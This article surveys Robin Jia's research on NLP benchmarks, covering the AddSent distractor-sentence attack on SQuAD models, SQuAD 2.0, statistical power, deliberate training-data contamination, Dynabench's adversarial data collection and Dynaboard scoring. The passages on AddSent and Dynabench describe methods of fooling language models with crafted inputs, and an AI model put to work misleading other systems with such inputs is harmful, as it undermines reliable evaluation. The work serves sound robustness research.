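# Robin Jia's work on NLP leaderboards: Dynabench and item response theory

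## What is wrong with fixed test sets, and Robin Jia's earlier work on them

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to read, classify and write human language. Researchers compare these systems, called models, on benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a task, a set of test examples with known correct answers, and a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their score on a benchmark. Most benchmarks are static, meaning that their test examples stay the same after release.

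In 2021 the NLP researcher Robin Jia co-authored two papers that proposed changes to this arrangement. *Dynabench*, by Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, presented a web platform where people write new test examples to fool current models. *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, by Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, kept the fixed test set but changed the scoring, using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The Dynabench paper lists Jia at Facebook AI Research, where he spent a year as a visiting researcher. The other lists him at the University of Southern California (USC), where he then became an assistant professor.

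### How a benchmark works: SQuAD

Both papers draw on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by paying crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation is water vapor that condenses and "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". Every answer is an unbroken stretch of text from the paragraph, so a computer can easily mark responses.

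The creators randomly split the articles into a training set (80%), from which models learn, a development set (10%) for checking models during development, and a test set (10%) for the official score. The organizers keep the test set hidden and run each submitted model on it themselves.

SQuAD has two scoring rules. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer is identical to one that a person gave, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough". The exact match score is zero. Both of the model's words are in the reference, so precision is 1, but they are only two of the reference's four words, not counting "the", so recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.67. The model's overall score is the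 average across all questions. In 2016 the creators' best model reached an F1 of 51.0, against 86.8 for people.

### The case against static benchmarks

That gap closed quickly. On the official SQuAD leaderboard, which uses a revised version 1.1, people score 82.3 on exact match, and a model had passed them by March 2018. The same thing happened to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks from 2018. Its creators thought it was beyond the methods of the day, but Kiela and colleagues point out that it saturated within a year, meaning the best models scored so high that the benchmark no longer separated them. Models soon led the leaderboard of its harder successor, SuperGLUE, as well. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks.

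If a benchmark tests a task fairly, saturation may simply mean that models can do the task. The more serious criticism is that high scores overstate what models can do, because models find statistical shortcuts. A model that returns the only date in a paragraph whenever a question begins with "when" will often be right without understanding the question or the paragraph. Test questions usually come from the same writers and procedure as the training questions, so a shortcut that works on one set tends to work on the other. Kiela and colleagues cite a similar problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the second sentence alone can reveal the label.

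Ranking models by their average score can also be misleading. Rodriguez and colleagues observe that nearly all leaderboards use a statistic such as average accuracy, which counts every example equally. But a question that every model answers correctly doesn't affect the ranking, and a question with a wrong answer in the key can distort it by taking a point from the models that got it right. The average also doesn't show which questions a model failed, and two models with equal averages may have failed very different ones.

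### Distracting sentences

Jia's work on evaluation began with a study of these shortcuts. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added to the end of SQuAD paragraphs a sentence that looked relevant to the question but didn't change the correct answer. When asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading model correctly answered John Elway. After they added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who "had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered Jeff Dean.

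Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps:

1. A program alters the question, swapping nouns and adjectives for antonyms, and names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
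4. Crowdworkers repair the grammar, and others discard any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the true answer.

AddSent then tries each surviving sentence on the model under test and keeps the one that lowers its F1 score the most. On 1,000 questions from the development set, the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang had used only four of the sixteen while designing the attack, so the weakness was general. A harsher variant, which adds ten English words without regard to grammar, lowered the average F1 of those four models to 6.7.

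Jia and Liang gave the altered paragraphs to people to check whether the added sentences were simply confusing. People's F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of this drop comes from counting only the worst result among up to five added sentences, since with five attempts someone is likely to get any given question wrong. With one approved sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, while the sixteen models averaged about 47. When the four main models were wrong, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

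Nobody writes paragraphs like these, so the drop in scores is a poor estimate of how often a model would fail in ordinary use. But it is good evidence that a model could score in the high 70s on SQuAD while barely distinguishing a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it.

Jia and Liang also tried to fix the problem by training a model on paragraphs with distracting sentences. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the distracting sentence to the front of the paragraph and used a different set of fake answers, the retrained model's F1 was only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Any fixed collection of trick questions has this problem, because models can learn the patterns the questions share.

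The same caution applies to recent results. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, trained small models partly on adversarial examples and reached 89.9% exact match on the AddSent questions, almost level with 90.7% on ordinary SQuAD. The 2017 attack is close to solved for models trained on such examples, but other distractions may still mislead them. Developers of large models have kept using the adversarial questions. Meta tested its models on them, alongside questions from Dynabench, for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

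### Unanswerable questions

Keyword matching worked so well on SQuAD partly because every question had an answer in its paragraph. A model could pick the most likely phrase without checking whether the text supported it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which combines the old questions with 53,775 new ones that the paragraph does not answer. A model gets credit on the new questions only if it abstains.

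Crowdworkers had to make each new question relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and, separately, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The paragraph doesn't answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but the Act is a plausible wrong answer. For both people and models, about half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible wrong answer.

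The best model tested had an F1 of 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5 and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. Unlike the sentences from AddSent, the unanswerable questions stayed hard for models trained on thousands of similar ones, probably because the people who wrote them found many different ways to make a question unanswerable. The writers also made mistakes, and in a sample of 100 supposedly unanswerable questions, 7 had an answer.

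SQuAD 2.0, published in June 2018, was still a static benchmark, and models soon outscored people on it. By March 20, 2019, a model on the leaderboard had reached 87.1 exact match and 89.47 F1, narrowly above the human scores of 86.8 and 89.45. By June 2021, the leading entry had reached 90.9 exact match and 93.2 F1.

SQuAD is now a basic check on small models. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open language models, lists SQuAD scores between 86.0 and 93.5 for twelve models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). *Byte Language Models* (2026) includes SQuAD in a test suite labeled "Base-Easy", where a model with only 3 billion parameters reaches 90.5% when it ranks candidate answers. Scores this high leave almost no room to distinguish between the leading models, which are far larger.

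### Test sets too small for the claims made on them

As the top scores get closer together, test sets may be too small to tell systems apart. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), which Jia co-authored, examined whether popular test sets were large enough to detect the improvements that researchers reported. The paper measured statistical power, the probability that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. By convention, 80% power is adequate.

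The standard significance test for two models on the same examples, McNemar's test, uses only the examples on which one model is right and the other wrong. If model A alone is right on 40 of 1,725 test examples and model B alone on 30, model A leads by 0.58 percentage points. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, or 100/70, about 1.4. Significance at the usual 5% level requires 3.84, so this lead could easily be luck. The other 1,655 examples don't affect the statistic, which illustrates that examples differ in how much they reveal.

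Card and colleagues estimated the smallest gain over the best existing model that each test set could detect with 80% power, and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record. The table gives some of their figures as of May 2020.

| Test set | Task | Examples | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | Inference about pronouns | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
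| MRPC | Spotting paraphrases | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| MNLI (matched) | Inference between sentences | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | Spotting duplicate questions | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Question answering | 8,862 | 0.56 | 2.23 |

The three smallest sets, all part of GLUE, could not reliably detect gains of the size researchers reported on them. Card and colleagues predicted that only 46% of the published comparisons they reviewed had adequate power. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. Low power also means that the gains that do reach significance tend to be exaggerated, because on a small test set a difference usually has to be inflated by chance to pass.

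SQuAD 2.0's large average gain in the table comes from its early years. On the later leaderboard, the top ten entries are within half a point of each other on exact match, which is less than the smallest difference the test set could detect (0.56 points). Their order is therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

A larger test set would solve the problem of noise but not of shortcuts. Jia's main concern has remained models that do well on familiar data and badly elsewhere. In *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation*, the abstract of a seminar talk, Jia (2022) wrote that NLP models achieve "impressive accuracies on in-distribution benchmarks", whose test examples resemble the training data, but are "unreliable out-of-distribution". One remedy he proposed was to make static benchmarks harder by building test sets from rare examples in the data.

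### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test examples in a model's training data, was a smaller worry when developers trained models on the training set that came with a benchmark. The worry grew as developers began to train on much of the public web, where many test sets are available in plain text. A model may then get a question right because it has seen the answer.

The effect is hard to measure in a finished commercial model because outsiders rarely know what was in its training data. Jia's group at USC, the ALLeGRo Lab, and collaborators therefore contaminated models on purpose. In *Hubble*, accepted to the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens (words and word fragments). One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same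 text with extra passages mixed in, including questions from established benchmarks. The researchers chose at random which questions to insert and how often, from zero to 256 times, so they could attribute differences in accuracy to the insertions.

A single copy was enough to raise accuracy on the inserted questions from three of the test sets (PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA) in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. On benchmark questions that had not been inserted, the contaminated models generally did no better than the clean ones, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some settings of HellaSwag. They did worse on such questions from WinoGrande, which tests common-sense reasoning about ambiguous words. Some of what the models memorized was tied to the exact form of the text. When the researchers inserted WinoGrande questions as multiple choice and tested them as fill-in-the-blank, accuracy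 fell as the number of copies rose.

Contamination of this kind raises a score without a matching gain in ability, and no standard correction would remove the effect, because it varies with the benchmark, the format and the training run. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had a weaker effect in a larger training corpus, and that models forgot test questions which appeared only in the first quarter of training. Larger models, however, memorized from fewer copies. Commercial models are bigger than Hubble's, which should strengthen the effect, but they also train on far more text (15 trillion tokens for Llama 3), which should weaken it. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much contamination inflates the scores of the leading models.

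## Dynabench: collecting examples from people who try to fool a model

Dynabench, which Facebook launched in September 2020, lets people write test examples for a trained model and see how it responds. Because people write the examples after the model has finished training, the examples can't be in its training data. Seeing the responses also lets people target the model's actual weaknesses instead of guessing at them.

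### One cycle of collection

Sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, provides a simple example of the procedure.

1. An annotator opens the task in a web browser. Many tasks show a context, such as a paragraph to ask about or a sentence to edit.
2. The annotator writes an example and gives the correct answer. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) describes a positive restaurant review that begins "The tacos are to die for!" and adds that it "stinks" not to be able to return soon.
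3. The target model, which the annotator is trying to fool, answers almost immediately. If it labels the review negative, the attempt has succeeded.
4. The annotator can explain why their own answer is right and why the model may have gone wrong. A separate tool shows which words most influenced the model.
5. Other people check the example. Without this step, an annotator could "fool" the model simply by giving a wrong answer as the correct one.
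6. Researchers test models on the confirmed examples and use the collected data to train stronger ones. When new models get most of the old examples right, one of them can become the target, and the next round begins.

Kiela and colleagues chose this adversarial setup because they care more about the worst case than the average case. A test set that resembles the training data measures average performance, but a system in a critical role also has to cope with input its developers didn't expect. That is a good reason to look for failures. However, a model that annotators fool a third of the time won't necessarily fail that often with ordinary users, most of whom aren't trying to trick it.

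### The validated model error rate

The platform's main measure is the validated model error rate (vMER), the percentage of all written examples on which other people confirm that the model made an error. A lower rate means the model is harder to fool. Suppose annotators write 1,000 examples and 400 seem to fool the model. If validators confirm 330 of these errors, the vMER is 330/1,000, or 33%. In the other 70 cases, the annotator's answer was wrong or debatable.

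The rate also depends on the annotators and the interface, so Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing it across tasks. Trained specialists may find more errors than casual crowdworkers, and annotators may write different examples when given a sentence to edit than when given a blank box. Tasks also differ in their target models and in how they define an error. In question answering, the software counts an answer as wrong if it shares too few words with the annotator's, while hate speech detection has only two possible labels.

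Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial NLI* that, even within one task, a fall in the rate at which annotators fool the model is evidence of a better model only if the annotators' skill and the difficulty of the contexts stay the same.

### The first four tasks

Dynabench started with four English-language tasks. Kiela and colleagues reported these figures in 2021:

| Task | What the model does | Rounds | Examples | vMER |
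|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Decides whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | Finds the answer to a question in a paragraph | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | Labels a text positive, negative or neutral | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | Decides whether a text is hateful | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

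The question-answering task has the same format as SQuAD 1.1. The first round had three target models, and the second used a model trained on both SQuAD and the first-round questions.

For the sentiment dataset *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) began with real sentences from Yelp reviews. They looked for sentences that their model had probably misclassified, such as those it labeled positive in one-star reviews, and had five people label each one. They then asked crowdworkers on Dynabench to fool a newer model. Some workers wrote sentences from scratch, and others edited a sentence from a real review. The edited sentences were closer to natural ones in length and vocabulary.

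Two of the rates in the table don't match the papers behind the tasks. Nie and colleagues, who collected the first three rounds of inference data, give a verified error rate of 9.52%. The Dynabench total has only about 1,000 more examples than their dataset, far too few to raise the rate to the table's 33%. For hate speech, *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) reports an error rate of 36.6% on the same number of examples. Kiela and colleagues don't explain either difference. The safer conclusion is that annotators fooled the models of the time in roughly 10% to 45% of attempts, depending on the task.

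### Adversarial NLI

The inference data comes from Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which Nie and colleagues collected before Dynabench existed. They showed crowdworkers a short passage and a target label: definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. Each worker had to write a statement that fit the label but would be labeled differently by the model. In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neither".

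Workers had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people then checked each successful attempt, and a third broke ties. The target model in the first round was BERT, a language model from 2018. Rounds 2 and 3 used the stronger RoBERTa, and the software randomly picked one of several versions at each turn so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single one.

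| Round | Target model | Source of passages | Verified error rate | RoBERTa's accuracy after training on all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 18.33% | 73.8% |
| 2 | RoBERTa, trained partly on round 1 | Wikipedia | 8.07% | 48.9% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, trained partly on rounds 1 and 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides | 8.60% | 44.4% |

The last column shows accuracy on test sets that contain only confirmed errors of the target model, which makes them much harder than a random sample of what the workers wrote. Guessing would score 33%. The same RoBERTa model scored 92.6% on SNLI, an older static benchmark for inference. Nie and colleagues also trained BERT and XLNet on all three rounds. BERT, like RoBERTa, stayed below 50% on rounds 2 and 3, while XLNet scored 50.7% on round 2 and 48.3% on round 3.

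Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the statements alone. It scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, almost as high as when it also had the passages. They took this as a sign of how hard the test sets were. But the scores were also well above chance, so adversarial collection had reduced but not eliminated the clues to the labels in the statements' wording.

### How later models score on ANLI

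These scores are from 2019, and models have since improved. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, reported that smaller versions of the model scored at chance on ANLI. On round 3, the full model, with a few solved examples in its prompt, closed almost half the gap between chance and the best score.

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six models from Meta and Mistral, the largest with 405 billion parameters. None exceeded 70% on round 3, although the largest were near saturation on some other inference benchmarks. All six were base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

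In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six models of up to 30 billion parameters, all of which had gone through such training. The models' macro-F1 scores (F1 averaged over the three labels) on round 3 ranged from 45.5 to 61.5 without solved examples in the prompt, and the best score with examples was 66.84.

Round 3 has therefore lasted far longer than SQuAD 2.0, where a model passed the human scores within a year. Some of this may be due to neglect, since Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose developers had reported an inference score at release. The models in the 2026 test were also much smaller than the leading ones, so these results don't show whether the best current models have saturated ANLI.

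ANLI can still expose differences that easier benchmarks miss. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) compared classifiers that read text with classifiers that saw only a graph of facts extracted from it. Switching to graphs lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on SNLI but by 9 to 14 points on ANLI.

### Hate speech

For hate speech, Vidgen and colleagues hired and trained 20 annotators instead of using crowdworkers. The annotators first tried to fool a RoBERTa classifier trained on about 469,000 entries from existing datasets. After each round, the researchers retrained the model with the new data.

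In rounds 2 to 4, half of the entries were minimally edited versions of other entries, with the opposite label. For example, an annotator might redirect an insult from an ethnic group to "the local council", or negate a hostile claim about Muslims. The two versions share most of their words, so a model that relies only on keywords will get one of them wrong.

The share of entries that fooled the target model fell from 54.7% in round 1 to 34.3% in round 2, 27.8% in round 3 and 27.7% in round 4. The small change between the last two rounds probably understates the model's improvement, because the annotators were also getting better at fooling it. Macro-F1 on the round 4 test set rose from 60.9 for the first target model to 76.0 for the last.

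The error rate also gave annotators an incentive to repeat themselves. In round 2, some wrote many sentences from one template, changing only the name of the group, partly to raise the number of errors they found. Vidgen and colleagues then banned templates.

They also tested the models on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short texts that test 29 specific skills, such as recognizing when someone quotes hate speech in order to condemn it. The first target model got 60% right. Kiela and colleagues report 94% for the last model, and Vidgen and colleagues report 95%. The best of four earlier systems had scored 77%.

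This is a large gain on texts from outside the project, but HateCheck was not fully independent of it. In round 2, the organizers gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck tests for similar ones. Vidgen and colleagues also found 21 near-identical texts in the two datasets. They add that a high score on HateCheck is evidence only that a model lacks particular weaknesses.

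### Dynaboard: ranking models on several measures

New rounds of data collection create a problem for leaderboards, because older models haven't been tested on the new data. *Dynaboard*, a paper by Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues including Jia, proposed a solution at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. Developers upload the model itself instead of reporting a score. The platform runs every model on the same hardware and can rerun old models whenever a new test set appears.

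Dynaboard measures five things:

- **Performance** is accuracy, F1 or another standard score for the task.
- **Throughput** is the number of examples the model processes per second.
- **Memory** is the average amount the model uses, which the software subtracts from a 16 GB maximum so that a higher number is better.
- **Fairness** is how often the answer stays the same after a program swaps gendered words, or replaces a name with one more common in another ethnic group, such as "James" with "Jamal".
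- **Robustness** is how often the answer stays the same after a program adds typing errors or rephrases the text.

These measures have different units, so Ma and colleagues convert them all into points of performance before combining them into a "Dynascore". The idea comes from economics. If models tend to give up a certain amount of memory for one more point of performance, that amount can serve as an exchange rate. The calculation has five steps, shown here for the fairness of DeBERTa, the top model on the inference task:

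1. Sort the models by performance. DeBERTa comes first with 69.54 and RoBERTa second with 69.07.
2. For each pair of neighbors, divide the difference in fairness by the difference in performance, ignoring signs. DeBERTa's fairness is 91.97 and RoBERTa's is 90.94, so the ratio is 1.03/0.47, or about 2.2.
3. Average the ratios over all neighboring pairs. For the seven models on this leaderboard, the average is about 5.5, so 5.5 points of fairness are worth one point of performance.
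4. Divide the model's fairness by this rate. DeBERTa gets 91.97/5.5, or about 16.7.
5. Repeat for the other measures and take a weighted average. By default, performance has a weight of one half and the other four measures have one eighth each.

DeBERTa gets 34.77 points from performance, 2.09 from fairness, 1.46 from robustness, 0.19 from throughput and 0.11 from memory. The total is about 38.6, close to the published 38.83.

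Users can change the weights, and the ranking updates immediately. An engineer who needs a model for a small device might put most of the weight on memory and throughput.

A single pair of models can distort the default exchange rates, because two models with nearly equal performance can produce a very large ratio. On the inference task, ALBERT and T5 differ by only 0.13 points in performance but by 8.44 GB in memory, a ratio of about 65. This pair raises the average ratio for memory from about 1.4 to 12, so memory counts about an eighth as much as it would without the pair. Ma and colleagues describe the default rates as a starting point for users to adjust. They also warn against quoting a Dynascore on its own, since it changes whenever someone adds a model.

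With the default weights, ranking models by Dynascore differs from ranking them by performance alone in only two places across the four tasks. In one of them, a program that always guesses the most common sentiment label ranks above FastText, a simple text classifier that performs much better (53.3 against 35.9). The program has perfect scores for fairness and robustness because its answer never changes.

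### The platform after 2021

At first, adding a task to Dynabench took months of programming. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to writing a short configuration file. By then the platform had 24 tasks, 559,229 examples from 5,595 crowdworkers, and 589 uploaded models. Some tasks used images, and some did not involve fooling models. For example, the organizers of a translation competition covering more than 10,000 language pairs used the leaderboard without collecting any data.

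In 2022 Dynabench moved from Meta, formerly Facebook, to MLCommons, the engineering consortium that runs the MLPerf hardware tests. MLCommons planned to use it for DataPerf, a competition in which participants submit datasets and the organizers compare the models trained on them.

Researchers still use data from the early rounds. In November 2026, Perez and colleagues tested models on ANLI round 3 and on the first round of adversarial questions, where the best F1 was 68.5. They used both as fixed test sets, so their work doesn't show whether anyone is still collecting new rounds on the platform.

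## Objections to Dynabench and what later experiments found

In the Dynabench paper, Kiela and colleagues discussed several objections and conceded that some were valid. One objection was that the platform only suited tasks where it is easy to tell whether a model's answer is wrong, and they left models that write free text to further research. Other objections apply even when answers are easy to mark: the examples may be unnatural, the test sets may be unfair to some models, the data costs more to collect, and static benchmarks may already rank models well enough.

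### Unnatural examples

People trying to fool a model write odd questions, and a model trained on them might get better at odd questions and worse at ordinary ones. Kiela and colleagues called this "a real risk" and cited an earlier study in which training only on adversarial questions had this effect. But in that study, models trained on adversarial and ordinary questions together did well on both. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommended mixing the two kinds for testing as well as training.

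*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized experiment in which 741 crowdworkers wrote questions about the opening 100 words of Wikipedia articles. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a newer model, ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions with no model present. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and workers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model.

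The researchers then built training sets of equal size from the passages where someone had fooled BERT. One set contained the questions that fooled it, another contained random questions from the group facing BERT, and a third contained ordinary questions, with the same number of each per passage. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for a RoBERTa model trained on each set. In the lower three rows, the model also trained on the 23,100 existing questions that the target models had learned from.

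| Training questions | Adversarial questions aimed at RoBERTa | DROP | SQuAD | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 21.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 33.8 |
| Random, from the group facing BERT | 21.3 | 38.1 | 65.4 | 39.5 |
| Ordinary | 12.8 | 24.4 | 66.4 | 44.0 |
| Existing + fooled BERT | 25.2 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 33.9 |
| Existing + random | 24.6 | 46.5 | 65.3 | 41.6 |
| Existing + ordinary | 16.1 | 40.2 | 66.6 | 44.2 |

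Training on adversarial questions raised scores on the two test sets whose writers also had to fool a model, but lowered them on SQuAD and NewsQA. The pattern was similar for BERT. On 9 of 12 outside test sets, BERT scored significantly higher after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones, by more than 10 points on six of them.

Training on the mixture only partly worked. The models stayed about as accurate as before on questions like the existing ones, but on most of the outside test sets, adding ordinary questions helped at least as much as adding adversarial ones.

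Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT made the results worse, probably because it narrowed the range of questions. Workers seem to have noticed that BERT was good at dates. In the validation set, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT.

This experiment had only one round. If researchers retrain the target model after each round, annotators have to keep finding new weaknesses, and the data may eventually cover most of the task. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), which Jia wrote with three coauthors, tested this idea with 20 rounds.

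To make 20 rounds affordable, the researchers used only ten paragraphs, all from the free e-book library Project Gutenberg. Crowdworkers wrote statements that a paragraph either definitely supported or did not. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers kept every statement that passed, whether or not it had fooled the model.

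For the test set, NLP researchers had written about 1,000 statements without a model, on the same ten paragraphs. After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate, but it then stopped improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the group facing the updated target reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate.

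The data from the updated target also helped ALBERT, a model that nobody had tried to fool. It reached 85.8% when trained on that data and 83.1% when trained on the ordinary data. Wallace and colleagues attribute the advantage to more varied and complex statements with fewer shortcuts. A model given only the statements, without the paragraphs, correctly predicted 75.4% of the labels in the ordinary data but 69.7% in the data from the updated target.

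These results are compatible with those of Kaushik and colleagues, who ran only one round, because ordinary data also gave better results in the early rounds of the 20-round study. The two studies also tested their models differently. Wallace and colleagues used the same paragraphs for training and testing, with about 700 training statements for each paragraph, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage and tested on unrelated datasets.

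When Wallace and colleagues tested their models on two unrelated inference datasets, the adversarial data gave no clear benefit. All the final models did about as well as the starting model, which had seen none of the new data. The evidence therefore supports using many rounds of adversarial collection to cover a narrow domain thoroughly, but not to make models more reliable in general. Neither study tried many rounds over thousands of passages, which would be closer to the original plan for Dynabench.

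### Test sets tied to the target model

Adversarial examples could make a good test even if they are poor training data, but a test made of one model's errors is unfair to that model. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, with 20 errors in common. They are equally accurate, but on a test made of A's 100 errors, A scores 0% and B scores 80%.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, conclude that finding examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can top the leaderboard by making different errors rather than fewer, since the test set doesn't include the questions that would expose its errors. Developers could do this deliberately, for example by avoiding the training data of the model used to find the examples. The test set may also omit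 skills that model already has, even though a good test of the task should include them.

This argument applies most directly to test sets like ANLI's, which contain only confirmed model errors, and less to the full set of examples that annotators write, many of which the target model gets right.

Kiela and colleagues answered that Dynabench could use several target models with different designs, so that the examples don't depend on the quirks of any one of them. It could also test models on every earlier round and on good static test sets, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds. They compared this to software testing, where programmers keep old tests after writing new ones. They admitted that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet, but assumed that a varied group of good models would be a reasonable stand-in.

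The most detailed evidence comes from Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Having people write new examples against 18 different models would have been expensive, so they mostly studied a cheaper relative of the method, in which a program removes the easy examples from an existing test set:

1. Train a model on a small part of the training data, and use it to turn each example into a list of numbers.
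2. Train many simple classifiers on random subsets of these lists.
3. Remove the test examples that most of the classifiers get right.
4. Repeat until few examples are left to remove.

They filtered four datasets with each of the 18 models. Stronger models produced harder test sets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set, but after the strongest model had filtered it, none exceeded 45%, compared with 33% for guessing.

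The ranking of models changed depending on which model filtered the test set. A model almost always fell several places on the test set it had filtered, and it never rose. Some of the other changes in rank may be noise, because a few examples can change the order when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%.

Filtering also favored examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so the ranking depended more on debatable labels. Dynabench's validators should remove some of these examples, but a majority vote can still let others through.

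Phang and colleagues had less evidence on human-written examples. They trained models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored near chance, the largest DeBERTa models scored higher, and RoBERTa, the target in those rounds, scored well below chance. All models did worse on the adversarial questions from the first Dynabench round, but the stronger models still tended to score higher. Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion because they had only two target models to examine.

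The clearest unfairness is thus to the target model, and leaderboards can avoid it by leaving that model out. Using several target models may reduce the remaining bias. Phang and colleagues also suggest using several models for filtering, but note that this would take more resources and would not solve the problem of debatable labels. ANLI does not test this remedy well because the target models in rounds 2 and 3 were all versions of RoBERTa. For round 4, Kiela and colleagues used two models with different designs.

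Using several target models also wouldn't stop annotators from concentrating on a few weaknesses. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) warn that this concentration could give too much weight to rare cases.

To use adversarial examples more fairly, Bowman and Dahl suggest having people attack each model separately and comparing how hard it is to find errors. No model is then tested on questions designed to fool another, though the annotators attacking each model would have to be equally skilled.

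### Cost

An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, according to figures Kiela and colleagues obtained from the datasets' creators. Wallace and colleagues also found that adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones.

The cost of finding errors should rise as models improve, because more attempts fail. For ANLI, workers needed five or six attempts per confirmed error in the first round and about 12 in the second.

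Experts can fool models more often than crowdworkers, but they take longer. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of linguists and computer scientists won a contest to fool a question-answering model on Dynabench. Before the organizers' final validation, 62 of the team's 100 questions had fooled the model. The team needed 5 to 10 minutes per passage, sometimes with about ten people working together, while the crowdworkers in the study by Kaushik and colleagues took 2 to 3 minutes to write five questions.

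Kiela and colleagues replied that adversarial benchmarks might last longer, in which case the higher price "could turn out to be a bargain". Harder examples can also save money by allowing a smaller test set. Bowman and Dahl point out that an improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as one from 80% to 81%, but takes about 100 times as many examples to detect. They estimate that an ordinary inference test set with 500,000 examples and ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

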